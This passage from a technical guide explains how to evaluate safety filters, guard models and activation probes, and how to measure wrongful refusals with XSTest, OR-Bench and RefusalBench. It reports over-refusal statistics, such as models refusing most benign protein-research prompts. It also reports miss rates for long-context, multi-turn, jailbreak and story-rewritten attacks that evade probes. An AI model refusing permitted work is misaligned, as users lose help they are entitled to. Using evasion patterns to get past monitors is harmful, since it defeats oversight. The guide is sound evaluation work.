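Repeating the count at every threshold gives the points for a curve. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall, and the area under it (AUPRC) measures how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A *ROC curve* plots recall against the false positive rate. The ratio of harmful to harmless texts doesn't affect the ROC curve, but a filter for rare harm can use only its far left edge, where the false positive rate is below about 1%. The area under the whole ROC curve is a poor measure of performance in that range.

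### Why F1 misleads when harm is rare

By F1, the best threshold in the example is 0.50. In use, that setting would flag 8% of all prompts, and almost 99% of the flags would be wrong, because harmful prompts are so much rarer in the traffic than in the test set. An evaluator who knows a classifier's error rates can calculate its precision for any prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

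The mix of harmful and harmless examples also distorts comparisons between test sets. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of 0.92 on a set that is 44% harmful and 0.70 on one that is 7% harmful. Those are the proportions in XSTest and ToxicChat, two of the three public datasets in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*.

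That comparison covers 7,232 prompts from three datasets. ToxicChat supplies 5,083 real messages to a chatbot, WildGuardTest supplies 1,699 synthetic and human-written prompts, and XSTest supplies 450 prompts, of which the harmless ones contain alarming words. The headline score is the unweighted average of the three datasets' F1 scores. This stops ToxicChat from dominating, but it makes one XSTest prompt count about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. XSTest should probably get less weight when evaluating a classifier for a product that receives few prompts like it.

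Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). These are more useful than the average F1 because a developer can put them into the formula above. The company says it did the analysis independently, though it partnered on the comparison with NVIDIA, which supplies several of the models. It tested only prompts, so the results don't show how well the models screen responses.

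### How current guard models compare

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing guard models with its own, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives a selection, with all values multiplied by 100. AUPRC and F1 are averages over six datasets. The last two columns measure calibration (explained below), where lower values are better.

| Model | AUPRC | F1 | Calibration error | Log-loss |
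|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8 | 32.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9 | 47.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6 | 83.2 | 12.6 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 48.3 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 82.3 | 11.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 168.7 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but comes fourth by F1, because the researchers calculated F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for every model. On ToxicChat, its AUPRC is five points higher than LLaDA-Guard's, but its F1 is nine points lower. That F1 gap is partly due to the fixed threshold, and a developer who can choose a different one might get better results from Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat.

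Most guard models read a text and predict its label. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It flags the text if it does better when assuming the text is unsafe. This takes six passes through the model by default, while an ordinary guard model needs one.

A test of response screening needs safe answers to harmful prompts, such as refusals. Without them, a classifier could score well by judging only the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the models to judge the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. Two models with separate instructions for judging responses, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, hardly changed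 their answers.

These datasets are in English, and a model that does well on them can fail elsewhere. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, describe a guard model for Taiwan, which they made by training Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 more prompts, mostly from a Taiwanese chatbot and a Taiwanese discussion board. They tested it on 665 other prompts, of which 20% were unsafe:

| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
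|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.3% | 56.4% | 2.6% | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.965 |

Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts. About 69% of those misses were mock questions in a style popular on Taiwanese forums, which read like requests for gossip but are used to insult someone. Others used Hokkien slang written in Chinese characters. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Mandarin, but TWGuard also had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard and NemoGuard, which were trained on far more Mandarin text.

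TWGuard's performance also depends on the source of the test set. On ToxicChat its F1 was only 0.645, though this still beat Llama Guard 3's 0.538. TWGuard made many more errors on these prompts, which came from another source and were labelled by other people. ToxicChat's smaller share of harmful prompts explains almost none of the drop, since TWGuard would still score about 0.96 there at its earlier error rates.

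### Calibration and confident errors

Some products act on the score itself, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. This requires the classifier to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Evaluators measure calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions. The result is the *expected calibration error*. LLaDA-Guard has an error of 0.0875, so its confidence is off by about nine percentage points on average, compared with about 14 for Qwen3Guard.

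LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average calibration error, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset its error is 0.16, more than twice Llama Guard 3's.

*Log-loss* penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than uncertain ones. A mistake made at 60% confidence has a loss of 0.9, and one made at 99.9% has a loss of 6.9. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower calibration error than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log-loss, which suggests that it makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. Those mistakes are the hardest to manage, because raising the threshold doesn't remove them and reviewers who check only uncertain cases never see them.

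Lek and colleagues call an error overconfident if the model makes it with more than 90% confidence. They found a low rate of such errors for LLaDA-Guard and a substantially higher one for Qwen3Guard. A smaller test, NotInject, has 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attempts to hijack a model. LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them, so it made no confident errors. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each flagged five, one of WildGuard's with 99.4% confidence, and Granite Guardian flagged 20. Chance could explain the difference between none and five, but not the difference between none and 20. Because NotInject contains no harmful prompts, it can't be used to measure how often a classifier confidently labels a harmful prompt as safe.

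Good calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to traffic with a different prevalence of harmful texts. LLaDA-Guard converts its scores into probabilities by assuming that half of all texts are harmful. On such a mix, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who read the score as a 90% chance of harm would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

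### Testing each kind of input separately

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of input, so they designed their test to expose such failures. They tested *activation probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes these numbers anyway. For comparison, the researchers also prompted Gemini models to classify the same inputs.

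Their test has nine parts. Four contain only harmless inputs:

- ordinary short prompts, which are coding requests
- short hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
- multi-turn hard negatives, conversations about security that never become malicious
- ordinary long prompts, coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories, with more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average

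The other five sets contain attacks. Three have the same formats as the harmless sets: short requests, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and requests inside very long inputs. The remaining two disguise short attacks, either with publicly known *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) or by having Gemini rewrite each request as a story.

The table shows the error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and four of the probes. The researchers chose the "selected" probe for further study.

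| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Attention probe | Mean linear probe | 20-head MultiMax probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Hard negatives, short | 14.1% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% | 6.0% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 19.7% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 82.1% |
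| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| Multi-turn | 13.5% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% | 20.9% |
| Long | 6.1% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 7.6% |
| Rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% | 38.5% |
| **Weighted average error** | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 38.1% |

The mean linear probe misses 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +10 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request averages +10 by itself, but an input that includes the request among 900,000 tokens of code averages about −1.

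The MultiMax probe has the opposite problem. It uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so it caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long inputs. If one in 500,000 harmless tokens sets off such a probe by chance, the probe will flag 0.2% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and about 83% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

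None of these probes was trained on long inputs. An attention probe trained on them missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much. A developer who knows that users will send long inputs can prepare by either changing the probe's design or paying for long training data. The developer has to include long inputs in the test to find out how well the probe handles them.

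The mean linear probe misses nearly every long attack, but its weighted average, in which false positives on ordinary traffic count the most, is only 6.2%. Pooling short and long attacks would also hide this failure. If one attack in 100 were long, the probe would miss 14.5% of attacks overall, close to its figure for short ones. Another probe, an early product of Google's automated design system AlphaEvolve, has a weighted average of 2.9%, almost as good as the selected probe's 2.6%, but it misses 42.3% of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the selected probe.

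Kramár and colleagues also chose each threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. This is a harder test than a random split of one dataset, and more realistic, because users will send prompts unlike the ones the developer collected.

Even with this design, recall on a fixed test set is an upper estimate of recall against users who try to evade the filter, because those users can adapt to it.

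### Comparing at the same flag rate

A classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so evaluators need to compare classifiers at the same flag rate on ordinary traffic. They take an unlabelled sample of that traffic and set each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same share, say 0.2%. Then they measure recall on the labelled attacks. Precision equals recall × prevalence ÷ flag rate, so if the labelled attacks resemble those in real traffic, the classifier with higher recall will also have higher precision, and evaluators don't have to weigh one against the other.

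A model that only answers yes or no has a single flag rate, so the evaluator has to adjust the other classifiers to match it. Kramár and colleagues didn't set out to do this, but an appendix in which they give missed attacks less weight happens to bring the selected probe very close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's flag rate:

| | Probe, main results | Probe, appendix | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
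| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% | 20.9% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 69.6% | 33.9% |

In the main results, the probe misses about half as many short attacks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage disappears when the two flag about the same share of ordinary short prompts. The probe is still somewhat better on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but it misses about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as Gemini. A developer who saw only the main results could easily overrate the probe.

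### Contaminated test sets and conflicting policies

A classifier's score on a test set is too high if its training data included the same examples. This is hard to rule out for public datasets, because developers don't always publish their training data. Repeated examples can also be hard to spot. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 long attacks and found that 1,711 of them contained requests that were also in the short training prompts. Removing these left 436. A search for identical prompts would have missed the overlap, because the long versions surrounded the request with whole code repositories.

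Choosing a model by its test results is another way to contaminate a test. The same researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. For one of the best designs, the copy they kept had a test error of 2.5%. If they had picked the copy with the lowest test error, they would have reported 1.9%.

A model can also benefit from training data that has the same source as the test set but shares no examples with it. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of a guard model on three public datasets and tested each version on all of them. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

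| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

In every column, the version trained on the same dataset scores highest, by 6 to 13 points. The WildGuard model has this advantage in Artificial Analysis's comparison, because its developers trained it on WildGuardMix, and WildGuardTest is the test portion of that dataset. A six-point advantage on one of three datasets would add two points to its average.

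Some of the advantage probably comes from familiar topics and phrasing, and some from having learned what the dataset's annotators count as harmful. The second part doesn't reflect better quality, because datasets follow different policies. In the Taiwanese test, Qwen3Guard in its strict mode flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts, a false positive rate of 3.9%. Eighteen of the 21 were about politics, such as a request to write a neutral speech on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Chu and colleagues count such prompts as ordinary civic discussion, but under a policy that prohibits them, all 18 flags would be correct and the false positive rate would be 0.6%.

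Guard models in the same comparison may also follow different policies. Artificial Analysis ran one NVIDIA model with NVIDIA's own list of 23 categories, which includes profanity and copyright. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard needs the user to supply a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote one, which mentions neither. It then scored both models against labels that other people made under other policies. Using each model as intended is reasonable, but some of the measured errors will reflect differences between the model's policy and the labellers' policy. Before choosing a model, a developer should relabel a sample of the test prompts under their own policy and see whether the ranking changes.

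### Small samples and missing intervals

Many published comparisons have no confidence intervals, and the differences they report can be tiny. LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in average F1 is 0.08 points. TWGuard's false positive rate of 0.2% is a single error among 532 safe prompts, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.005% to 1.0%. This uncertainty hardly matters on the test set, but if only 0.1% of prompts were unsafe, TWGuard's precision could be anywhere from 8% to 95%, even if its recall is exactly 94%.

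Splitting a test into conditions makes this problem worse, because each part is smaller. The Gemini paper's main table has no error bars. Its percentages for multi-turn hard negatives are all consistent with a set of 61 conversations, so the selected probe's 11.5% would be seven errors, with an interval from about 6% to 22%. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 ordinary long prompts, but its true flag rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.45%.

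The paper gives intervals for some of the weighted averages, but they measure different things. For probes, the interval shows how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it shows the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples, which also affects the probes but isn't included in their intervals. A fairer comparison would resample the test examples for every classifier and also retrain the probes. If two classifiers are tested on the same examples, the evaluator should also calculate an interval for the difference between their results, which is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

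## Measuring wrongful refusals

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the policy allows. Either the filter or the model behind it can cause it, so the filter's false positive rate measures only part of the problem. Evaluators measure over-refusal by sending acceptable requests and counting how many are refused.

### Filters and refusal detectors

People use the term "refusal classifier" for both a blocking classifier, which causes refusals, and a program that checks whether a finished reply is a refusal. We call the second a *refusal detector* here.

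Errors in the refusal detector affect the filter's measured over-refusal rate. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of acceptable requests and shows the message "This request can't be processed." A detector that searches for "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" misses all of these blocks and gives an over-refusal rate of 0%. If the developer adds "I'm sorry" to the message, the measured rate rises to 2%, although the filter still blocks the same requests. The same detector would count a shop's chatbot as refusing when it writes "I'm sorry to hear that your parcel is late". It would also miss cases where the filter sends a request to a weaker fallback model, since that model does answer.

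### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Each is a short English question that resembles a dangerous one. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others ask about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones alone.

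In the original results, Llama 2 with its standard system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6% and partly refused 2%. By 2024, the test had become too easy for models such as Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly all the safe prompts.

An easy test can still show when a change has made a model worse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. In one version, the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, which on its own would look like a large improvement. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

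*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of prompts to get more and harder ones. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote toxic prompts in ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts meant to look suspicious but be safe. Three other models screened the rewrites by majority vote, which left 80,000 prompts. The benchmark also includes a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

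Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset and GPT-4o refused 7%. These figures are also from 2024, and they are high because the researchers selected prompts that models had refused. Cui and colleagues describe the full set as a better guide to normal use.

Choosing the hard subset this way may also have concentrated screening errors in it. When Cui and colleagues checked the three screening models, the vote let through 16% of toxic prompts. If 10% of the rewrites were toxic, their upper limit, 1.8% of the final set would be toxic, or about 1,400 prompts. Models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts than safe ones. If 20% of the toxic prompts and 1% of the safe ones met the criterion for the hard subset, about a quarter of that subset would be toxic, and models would be right to refuse those prompts.

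Neither set resembles ordinary use. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, which is why both teams wrote borderline prompts. Röttger and colleagues add that some of their prompt types, such as questions about discrimination against white grapes, are unlikely to come up in real conversations. A 10% refusal rate on either set therefore doesn't mean that users have 10% of their requests refused. The sets are better for comparing versions of a system and finding the kinds of question it mishandles.

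### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein research. The prompts come in 47 sets of three, and each set describes the same task for different targets. The *benign* version concerns an ordinary human protein, the *borderline* version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the *dual-use* version a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Each model received each prompt five times.

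For 18 of the models, three LLM judges rated the replies on a five-level scale from full compliance to no usable response. Two judges rated the other model. Replies blocked by a provider's filter counted as refusals and were not rated. The three judges each gave a different label to only 2% of replies, and in all but one of those cases the final label was still some form of refusal or non-response. The table shows refusal rates for eight of the models. The last column shows rates on a separate control set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse.

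| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Youden's J | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% |
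| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest raw refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused nearly everything, including 91.5% of the benign prompts. *Youden's J* accounts for such wrongful refusals by subtracting the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use prompts. J is 1 if a model refuses all the dual-use prompts and none of the benign ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but only the seventh-highest raw refusal rate.

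The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 shows the same problem within one product line. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 refused, plus 23 more, which raised the raw refusal rate by 16 points. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, and 21 of the 23 new refusals were on benign prompts.

J also has a weakness, because it counts the dual-use prompts as ones that models should refuse. These prompts describe research with a legitimate purpose, which some policies would allow. If only the control prompts count as prohibited, Gemini's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, far above Opus 4.6's 0.67. An evaluator has to decide what the policy prohibits before using J to rank models.

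The control set is also small. Five attempts at 15 prompts give 75 replies, and the published 95% interval for a model that refused all 75 is 95% to 100%. That interval is calculated as if the repeated attempts were independent. If a model always responds to a given prompt the same way, there are only 15 independent observations, and the interval is about 80% to 100%.

For the control set, Weidener and colleagues replaced the judges with a detector that looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply. They compared it with the judges on 150 other cases and found 97.3% agreement (kappa 0.94). In all four disagreements, the detector missed a hedged refusal. These figures imply that about 54 of the 150 cases were refusals, of which the detector caught about 50 (93%).

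That average may not hold for every model. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts according to the judges, but only 11% of the more blatant control prompts according to the phrase detector. The detector may have missed some refusals of the control prompts, since over a third of the model's dual-use refusals were indirect, deflecting or changing the task, and a phrase detector can easily miss those. The model may also really be that inconsistent.

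### Refusals by the provider's filter

Some refusals in RefusalBench came from a filter that the provider runs around the model. On the control set, all refusals recorded for Anthropic's models came from such a filter. Weidener and colleagues say their results describe Anthropic's whole service, including any filters, rather than the models alone.

In a test of other system prompts on 36 of the research prompts, an instruction to decline anything risky raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 87%. Opus 4.7 refused 94% to 100% of the time under every system prompt tested, which would make sense if a separate filter was causing the refusals.

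The researchers automatically recorded safety policy as the reason for every reply that a provider's filter had blocked. If the filter caused most of the Anthropic refusals, this rule largely explains why the paper reports that 99.8% of them cite safety policy. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of a few standard refusal templates than the paper suggests.

A refusal affects the customer the same way whether it came from the filter or the model, but the developer needs to know which, because loosening the filter won't help if the model would refuse anyway. To check this, developers can log each block and rerun the blocked requests with the filter off. Outside evaluators can only record the status code or standard message they receive.

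### When a block replaces a better answer

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested filters on 1,100 harmful medical queries (about covert poisoning, for example) and 1,000 benign questions from medical licensing exams. According to the paper's appendix, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign questions and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%.

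The paper's main table does not match its appendix. The table gives false positive rates of 7.4% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for ShieldGemma. It also lists ShieldGemma as blocking 1,044 of 1,100 harmful queries, which is 94.9%, but prints the rate as 98.5%. These differences affect the choice between the two filters. If 1% of queries were harmful, ShieldGemma's precision would be 43% by the appendix and 15% by the counts in the table. Llama Guard's would be about 12% to 13% either way.

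Exam questions are also a fairly easy test for a filter. Li and colleagues list one that Llama Guard wrongly blocked, about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients. Hospital staff would ask many such questions, so the false positive rate in a hospital could be higher than on exam questions.

The study also used an LLM judge to measure how the filters affected answers to harmful queries. The judge decided whether each reply was unsafe and gave it a "safe helpfulness" score. A reply scores well if it withholds the dangerous details but still offers useful guidance, for example by explaining a general safety principle and advising the person to see a doctor.

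| Model | Unsafe replies, no filter | Unsafe replies, Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness, no filter | Safe helpfulness, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 81.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6 | 1.3 |

The filter's value depends heavily on the model it is applied to. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it prevented about 17 unsafe replies out of 1,100 and replaced more than 1,000 good ones with a standard refusal. With OpenBioLLM-8B, it prevented about 680 unsafe replies, and there were far fewer good ones to replace.

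The score fell to 1.3 almost entirely because a standard refusal gets 0 and the filter blocked 98.6% of the queries. A better refusal message could recover some of the loss, for example by giving a crisis line to someone who asks about a lethal dose. But a fixed message can't respond to the person's situation as the model can. The unsafe rate of 1.6% is uncertain because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 9% of a validation sample.

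Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, make the same criticism of filters for models that accept images. A filter that checks only the request can't tell whether the model would answer a harmful request dangerously or decline it with a warning. Their method instead uses the model's internal state to predict whether the reply will be unsafe. They report that it is as safe as existing filters and causes far fewer over-refusals.

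An evaluator can measure this loss by generating the replies that the filter withheld. The block helped if the reply was unsafe and made no difference if it was a plain refusal. If the reply was safe and useful, the block made things worse, even where the request itself broke the policy.

### What detectors get wrong

*XSTest* compares human labels with those from two detectors: a list of refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge. The table gives the share of replies that each method counted as full or partial refusals. Although the models are old, the same kinds of mistake still occur.

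| Model | Prompts | Human labels | Phrase list | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with system prompt | 250 safe | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 250 safe | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 200 unsafe | 100% | 95.5% | 73.0% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety prompt | 200 unsafe | 96.5% | 67.0% | 68.5% |

The phrase list overstated GPT-4's refusals on safe prompts by more than half. When asked about disposing of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its reply by saying sorry about the hamster, and the list counted this as a refusal. The list also missed nearly a third of Mistral 7B's refusals on unsafe prompts. Cui and colleagues found that refusal rates from keyword matching and GPT-4 differed by at most 2.4 points for the two models they mention. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but false alarms and misses can cancel out in a total, and GPT-4 also misclassifies some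 replies.

The way an evaluator counts partial answers can greatly change the measured refusal rate. The judges in RefusalBench labelled 17% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's dual-use replies as refusals and another 64% as partial compliance, meaning that the model helped but left things out. Its refusal rate is therefore 17% if partial compliance counts as an answer and 81% if it counts as a refusal. RefusalBench also defines "strict refusal" inconsistently. Its three definitions give rates of 31%, 42% and 46% for GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts.

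*Safe alternatives* are hard to score without looking at the request. If someone asks how to smash a piñata and the model suggests decorating it instead, *XSTest* counts the reply as a full refusal. The medical study gives its best scores to replies that withhold dangerous details and offer safe guidance. Both approaches are reasonable, because an alternative is a poor reply to an acceptable request but often the best reply to a harmful one. The detector should label alternatives separately so that the evaluator can score them according to the request.

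Empty replies may come from a filter, a time limit or a technical fault. RefusalBench's phrase detector counts them all as refusals. Counting them separately and retrying the request is safer, because a fault will often disappear on the second attempt and a block usually won't.

*Failed judgements* are easy to overlook because the reply itself may be fine. In RefusalBench's test of other system prompts, one judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it saw, including long technical answers. When all three judges disagreed, RefusalBench used the most restrictive label, so this judge's failures could decide the result. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt was 93.3% with those labels counted as refusals and 15.0% without them.

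In *XSTest*, by contrast, Röttger and colleagues counted failed judgements as compliance. These were 11 replies that GPT-4 declined to classify, all from a version of Mistral 7B with no safety prompt. The choice was probably right, because the replies contained instructions for serious crimes. It would be risky as a general rule, since a judge can also fail on a refusal that repeats the harmful request. Evaluators can show how much the choice matters by calculating the refusal rate twice, once counting every failed judgement as a refusal and once counting none of them.

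### Validating a detector and correcting its count

Validation starts with a written definition of refusal that covers partial answers and alternatives. Two people then label a random sample of replies without seeing the detector's results. The sample must come from the system under test, because detectors work better on some models than on others. In the *XSTest* figures, the phrase list detected 95.5% of Llama 2's refusals of unsafe prompts but at most 69% of Mistral 7B's.

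The labels give the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of refusals that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other replies that it leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is a mixture of real refusals and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the same formula as the earlier one for LLM judges.

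Suppose a detector flags 300 of 5,000 replies to acceptable requests, or 6%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 97%. The corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.9%, which corresponds to these counts:

| | Refusal | Not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 156 | 144 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 4,661 | 4,700 |
| Total | 195 | 4,805 | 5,000 |

Almost half of the flags are false alarms, because ordinary answers outnumber refusals by nearly 25 to 1.

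The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. If the error rates come from 100 labelled refusals and 400 other replies, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 6.2%, mostly because of uncertainty in the specificity. The formula can give a negative rate when the detector flags fewer replies than its estimated false alarm rate alone would produce. A negative result is best read as a sign that the true rate is too low for this detector to measure.

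Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies saves work, but it gives the wrong sensitivity unless the evaluator weights the results. In the example, 200 flagged replies would contain about 104 refusals, and 200 unflagged ones would contain about 2. Dividing 104 by 106 gives a sensitivity of 98%. But each unflagged reply in the sample represents 23.5 replies, and each flagged one represents only 1.5. With those weights, the estimate is 77%, close to the true 80%, although it is based on only two missed refusals.

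Detector errors also shrink the measured difference between two systems. If a stricter filter raised the true over-refusal rate from 3.9% to 8%, the rate measured with this detector would rise from 6% to 9.2%. The measured increase is 3.2 points instead of 4.1 because the detector's errors scale every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.77 here.

That holds only if the detector makes the same errors on both systems, and training can change those errors. López-Ávila and colleagues used the guard model WildGuard both to choose the refusals they trained on and to count refusals in their tests. The trained model may have learned to refuse in wording that WildGuard detects, which would exaggerate the increase. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 74%, but it could easily account for a few percentage points.

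Adding a filter also changes the detector's errors, because the filter's standard message may always or never match the detector's phrases. A developer can avoid this by counting blocks from the filter's log and running the detector only on replies the model wrote.

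## Estimating precision and missed harm on live traffic

A filter can do very well on a test set and still be wrong about most of what it blocks in use, because harmful outputs are rare in ordinary traffic. The table shows a filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05% that screens 10 million outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
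| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 5,950 | 9,994,050 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,950 flags are correct, so precision is 16%. The same steps work for any filter. The number of correct flags is outputs × prevalence × recall, and the number of wrong flags is outputs × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels the number of outputs and leaves the precision formula used earlier to compare thresholds. It is often easier to work with the ratio of correct to wrong flags:

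correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Here the ratio is (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1,900, or 0.19, so there are 19 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 28%. Prevalence matters just as much. With the same error rates, precision would be 66% if 1 output in 1,000 were harmful and 2% if 1 in 100,000 were.

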